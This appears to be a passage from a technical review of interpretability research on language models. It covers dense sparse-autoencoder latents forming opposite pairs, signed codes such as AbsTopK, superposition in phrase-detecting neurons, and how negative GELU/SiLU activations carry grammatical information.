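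In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied dense latents, which are active on more than 10 per cent of tokens, mainly in Google's small language model Gemma 2 2B. For each pair of latents, they multiplied the cosine between the reading directions by the cosine between the writing directions, then recorded each latent's highest product. Both near-duplicates and near-opposites can give a product near 1, but the researchers checked that the high scores came from opposites. Most latents active on more than 30 per cent of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern also appeared in GPT-2 and with two designs of autoencoder.

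Latents that were active more often had higher scores, which is not what the toy models would suggest. In those models, antipodal pairs formed among rare features, but in Gemma the rare latents were less likely to have an opposite partner.

The number of features could explain part of the difference. The autoencoders had 16,384 latents for hidden vectors of 2,304 numbers, and a space of that size can hold at most 4,608 directions without positive overlap. If the directions were spread as evenly as possible, arranging them in opposite pairs would only reduce each feature's summed squared positive overlap from about 3.1 to 2.6. Unlike the toy model's readouts, these hidden vectors also do not pass straight into a ReLU. Later layers read them in several ways, some linear.

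To test whether dense latents are an artefact of training the autoencoder, Sun and colleagues removed the dimensions that the dense latents span from the model's hidden vectors and trained a new autoencoder on what remained. The new autoencoder learned far fewer dense latents than the original. Removing the dimensions spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect. The hidden vectors therefore vary along the directions of the dense latents on a large share of tokens.

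Some dense latents had recognisable functions. Several tracked how far a token was from the start of its sentence or paragraph, and one pair tracked how uncertain the model was about the next token. In other pairs, the active latent changed when the topic did. In one text, one latent of such a pair was active on facts about a casino, and the other was active on the search for a buyer. In another text, one of the same two latents was active on healthcare and the other on a press conference.

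Pushing the hidden vector towards either latent often moved the model's continuation towards the matching topic, so both ends of the direction affected the output. Another language model classified each continuation by which latent it matched. For this pair, it labelled 4 per cent of cases unclear when given examples from the same text, but 71 per cent when given examples from other texts. The two ends therefore do not seem to represent two fixed, mutually exclusive features. Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents.

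### Why a non-negative code creates pairs

The removal experiment shows that the direction belongs to the network, but the division into two latents may come from the autoencoder. Suppose a network stores one signed number α along a direction d, so that the hidden vector contains αd. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) points out that a non-negative code cannot represent both signs with one latent. It needs one latent with direction d, which has the value 0.8 when α = 0.8, and another with direction −d, which has the value 0.5 when α = −0.5. Like the two ReLUs that represent a signed feature, these latents are never active together.

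The stored number does not have to be signed. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derived the best non-negative code for data that vary along a single dimension. The autoencoder measures the data from an adjustable constant, its bias, and its loss includes a penalty proportional to the sum of its latents. When reconstruction is nearly perfect, this penalty is proportional to the total distance between the data and the bias, which is smallest when the bias is the median.

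For example, suppose a number takes the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally often, so its median is 2. One latent represents 3 and 4 by the values 1 and 2, and a latent with the opposite direction represents 1 and 0 by the same values. Over the five cases, the values of the two latents add up to 6, while those of a single latent measured from zero would add up to 10. So the autoencoder splits the number into an opposite pair even though the number is never negative.

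If the five values were 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2, the median would be 0 and one latent would be enough. The same is true whenever more than half of the data share the lowest value, and otherwise the best code has two latents. Dorrell proved that two always suffice, after first suspecting that a cluster of extreme values might need its own latent. With two latents, neither has to be active on more than half of the inputs, which is consistent with researchers' earlier finding of dense latents active on 10 to 50 per cent of inputs.

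For example, a network could store position in a sentence as one non-negative feature that counts the tokens since the last full stop. The autoencoder would still return an "early" latent and a "late" latent with opposite directions.

The autoencoder can also favour negative overlap between rare features. Dorrell cites a proof by Cui and colleagues that sparse autoencoders recover extremely sparse features if no two feature directions have a positive inner product. This is probably because a ReLU in the autoencoder removes negative interference, as it does in the ReLU output model. Autoencoders may therefore be most reliable for the arrangements that the toy models predict, which would bias a survey of feature directions towards those arrangements.

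### Codes that allow negative values

If the pairs arise because the code is non-negative, a code that allows negative latents should merge each pair into one latent. Zhu and colleagues propose AbsTopK, which keeps the k latents with the largest absolute values, including their signs, and sets the rest to zero. They trained it on four language models. In one comparison of sentences that differed only in the words "man" and "woman", they found a single latent that was positive for "man" and negative for "woman".

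That example shows that one signed latent can replace two non-negative ones. It is less certain that the dense pairs disappear. Dorrell says they do and credits Sun and colleagues with the finding, but the June 2025 version of their paper covers only JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders, which both have non-negative codes.

The evidence on reconstruction is mixed. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, AbsTopK was more accurate than the non-negative designs at most sparsity levels. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that AbsTopK reduced the error by 30 to 40 per cent on synthetic data but increased it on vectors from a language model and a vision model. The paper suggests that differences in training could explain the disagreement. AbsTopK still gave the most stable set of directions in both models.

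Better reconstruction with signed latents would not prove that a network's features are signed, because each signed latent can represent two opposite directions, giving the same number of latents roughly twice the capacity. According to *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a non-negative code uses two latents for every signed axis and can split one coherent direction into two mutually exclusive units.

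A signed code can make the reverse mistake. If a network stores "black stone" and "white stone" in opposite directions, it may return one latent for what the network uses as two features. The hidden vectors are the same whether the network uses two features or one signed feature, so an autoencoder trained only on those vectors cannot distinguish the two cases. The difference lies in how later layers use the direction. It makes sense to count two features if separate ReLUs pick out the positive and negative halves and send them to different places, whereas one signed feature is the simpler description if later layers use the whole range linearly.

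None of these studies directly tests whether trained language models place mutually exclusive features opposite each other. Such a test would need features identified without a non-negative autoencoder, and a record of how often each pair occurs together. Researchers could then compare mutually exclusive pairs with pairof similarly common features that sometimes co-occur. They would also have to account for meaning, because related features can cluster for reasons other than how often they co-occur. "French text" and "German text" rarely occur together, but a network may still give them similar directions because it handles both differently from English.

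### Phrases that share neurons

Mutually exclusive features do not always interfere negatively. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* searched Pythia language models, which use GELU, for neurons that respond to 21 two-word phrases, such as "social security" and "prime factors", but not to either word in other combinations. These features are mutually exclusive because only one two-token sequence can end at any given token. They are also binary.

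The researchers found many neurons that picked out a phrase almost perfectly in the test data but also responded to many unrelated phrases in a wider range of text. No single neuron could identify "social security", because other phrases activated each neuron at least as strongly. The sum of three such neurons' activations, however, separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else the researchers had observed. They believed this was the first example of superposition among the neurons of a real language model.

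A simple calculation shows why adding helps. Suppose each phrase activates three neurons with strength 1, and any two phrases share at most one neuron. The sum over the three neurons for "social security" is 3 when that phrase is present and at most 1 when a different phrase is present instead. A later readout can subtract 1, halve the result and apply a ReLU, which gives 1 for "social security" and 0 for any other phrase.

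Two phrases that share a neuron here have activation patterns with a cosine of ⅓, so the interference is positive. As with binary features spaced around a circle, a negative bias can remove this interference completely. The study predicted that neurons that detect phrases this way would have large input weights and large negative biases, and found this combination mainly in the early layers.

The features could not have pointed in opposite directions in the outputs of these neurons. If neurons return only positive numbers or zero, the activation patterns of two features cannot have a negative inner product. This is nearly true in Pythia too, because GELU outputs never fall below −0.17. Features can point in opposite directions only in the vectors before the activation function or in those passed between layers. The study looked for active neurons, so it does not show whether the phrases also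 pushed other neurons below zero.

### Information below zero

GELU and SiLU, unlike ReLU, pass small negative numbers on to later layers. *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models use these numbers by removing them from selected neurons.

A neuron's pre-activation is the number it computes before the activation function. The researchers recorded each neuron's pre-activations on Wikipedia text and rescaled them to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. They then compared the distribution with a normal distribution using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Wasserstein neurons are those with the largest distances, roughly the top 1 per cent in each layer. They tend to give very different pre-activations for similar input vectors.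 When the researchers selected neurons by this tendency instead, they found mostly the same neurons and reached the same conclusions.

The unusual part of these distributions lay mainly below zero in models with GELU or SiLU, and less so in OPT-1.3B, a language model with ReLUs.

Kong and colleagues removed the negative region by replacing the pre-activation a of each chosen neuron with max(a, 0), and changed nothing else. Their main tests used Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, which all use SiLU. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Changing 2 per cent of neurons in each layer doubled perplexity in Llama and Mistral, and changing 5 per cent doubled it in Qwen. The same change to randomly chosen neurons had a much smaller effect.

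A model that predicts text badly could do badly on every task, so the researchers added a second control. They applied the same change to more and more neurons, starting with those with the smallest Wasserstein distances, until perplexity had risen as much as it did for the top 1 per cent. This took about 35 per cent of the neurons in Llama, 50 per cent in Mistral and 20 per cent in Qwen.

They then tested grammar with two sets of sentence pairs, BLiMP and TSE. One sentence in each pair is grammatical, and a model answers correctly if it gives that sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

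| Model | Test | Unchanged | Top 1% changed | Random 1% changed | Matched perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.1 | 81.5 |
| Llama | TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 84.1 | 85.9 |
| Mistral | BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 83.2 | 82.8 |
| Mistral | TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 84.5 | 87.2 |
| Qwen | BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 82.4 | 81.3 |
| Qwen | TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 84.7 | 82.4 |

Llama's and Mistral's scores on TSE fell almost to chance. The matched control changed dozens of times as many neurons but left their grammar scores about the same or slightly higher. Llama's extra prediction errors were mostly on punctuation and function words, such as determiners and auxiliaries, rather than on nouns or verbs. Changing neurons in the early layers had the largest effect.

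On eight tests of knowledge and reasoning, the pattern was reversed in two of the models. Changing the Wasserstein neurons lowered the average score by about 4 points in Llama and 1 point in Mistral, while the matched control lowered it by about 11 points in Llama and 8 in Mistral. In Qwen, both changes lowered the score by about 2 points, so the evidence that the Wasserstein neurons have a special link to grammar is weaker for that model.

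### How the negative values could carry a signal

One neuron in Pythia 1.4B illustrates a possible mechanism. It separated function words with similar input vectors, such as "for" and "the". In eight of the ten pairs it separated most strongly, both words had negative pre-activations, one further below zero than the other. GELU preserves some of this difference because it dips below zero for negative inputs. A pre-activation of −0.75 gives an output of −0.17, while one of −3 gives −0.004.

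Doubly negative pairs were common in Pythia, but in Llama most of the strongly separated pairs had one positive and one negative pre-activation. Removing the negative region also erases the whole difference between two negative values but only part of the difference between a negative and a positive one. Kong and colleagues therefore treat the link between doubly negative pairs and grammar as suggestive.

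Another control supports the view that the sign itself matters. When the researchers made the negative outputs of 2 per cent of neurons positive, keeping their size, perplexity rose from 6.5 to 2,277, far more than when they set the negative outputs to zero. Replacing SiLU with ReLU for positive inputs alone had little effect, so the curve's shape above zero was not important.

These experiments show that the trained models rely on some negative outputs, but not that a model needs them to learn grammar, since a model trained with ReLUs would have adapted to their absence. The result also may not extend to most neurons. Removing the negative outputs of a random 1 per cent of neurons barely affected the scores, which could mean that those outputs were mostly noise or that each carried only a little information.

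### What this means for interference

Kong and colleagues did not measure interference between known features, but their result undermines the assumption that readouts below zero can absorb interference without harm. Suppose a GELU neuron has a pre-activation of −0.75 and the next layer uses its output of −0.17 as a signal. Interference of −1 from another feature lowers the pre-activation to −1.75 and changes the output to −0.07, which removes more than half of the signal. With a ReLU, the output would have been zero before and after, so the next layer would have received neither signal nor error.

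Interference can also create a false signal. A next-layer weight of −6 turns an output of −0.17 into a contribution of about +1. If interference pushes a neuron from its correct value of zero to −0.75, the next layer receives the same +1. The earlier calculations for negative readouts under GELU and SiLU treat each output as final, so they leave out this amplification. A network that relies on small negative outputs needs large weights to read them, and those weights also amplify any interference.

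In Llama, Mistral and Qwen, each MLP neuron also multiplies its SiLU output by a second number, which the layer computes separately from the same input and which can be positive or negative. At a pre-activation of −1.28, SiLU returns −0.28, and if the second number is −5, the product is +1.4. Interference that lowers the pre-activation can therefore raise the neuron's output, so the sign of the overlap between two directions no longer determines whether the output is too high or too low.
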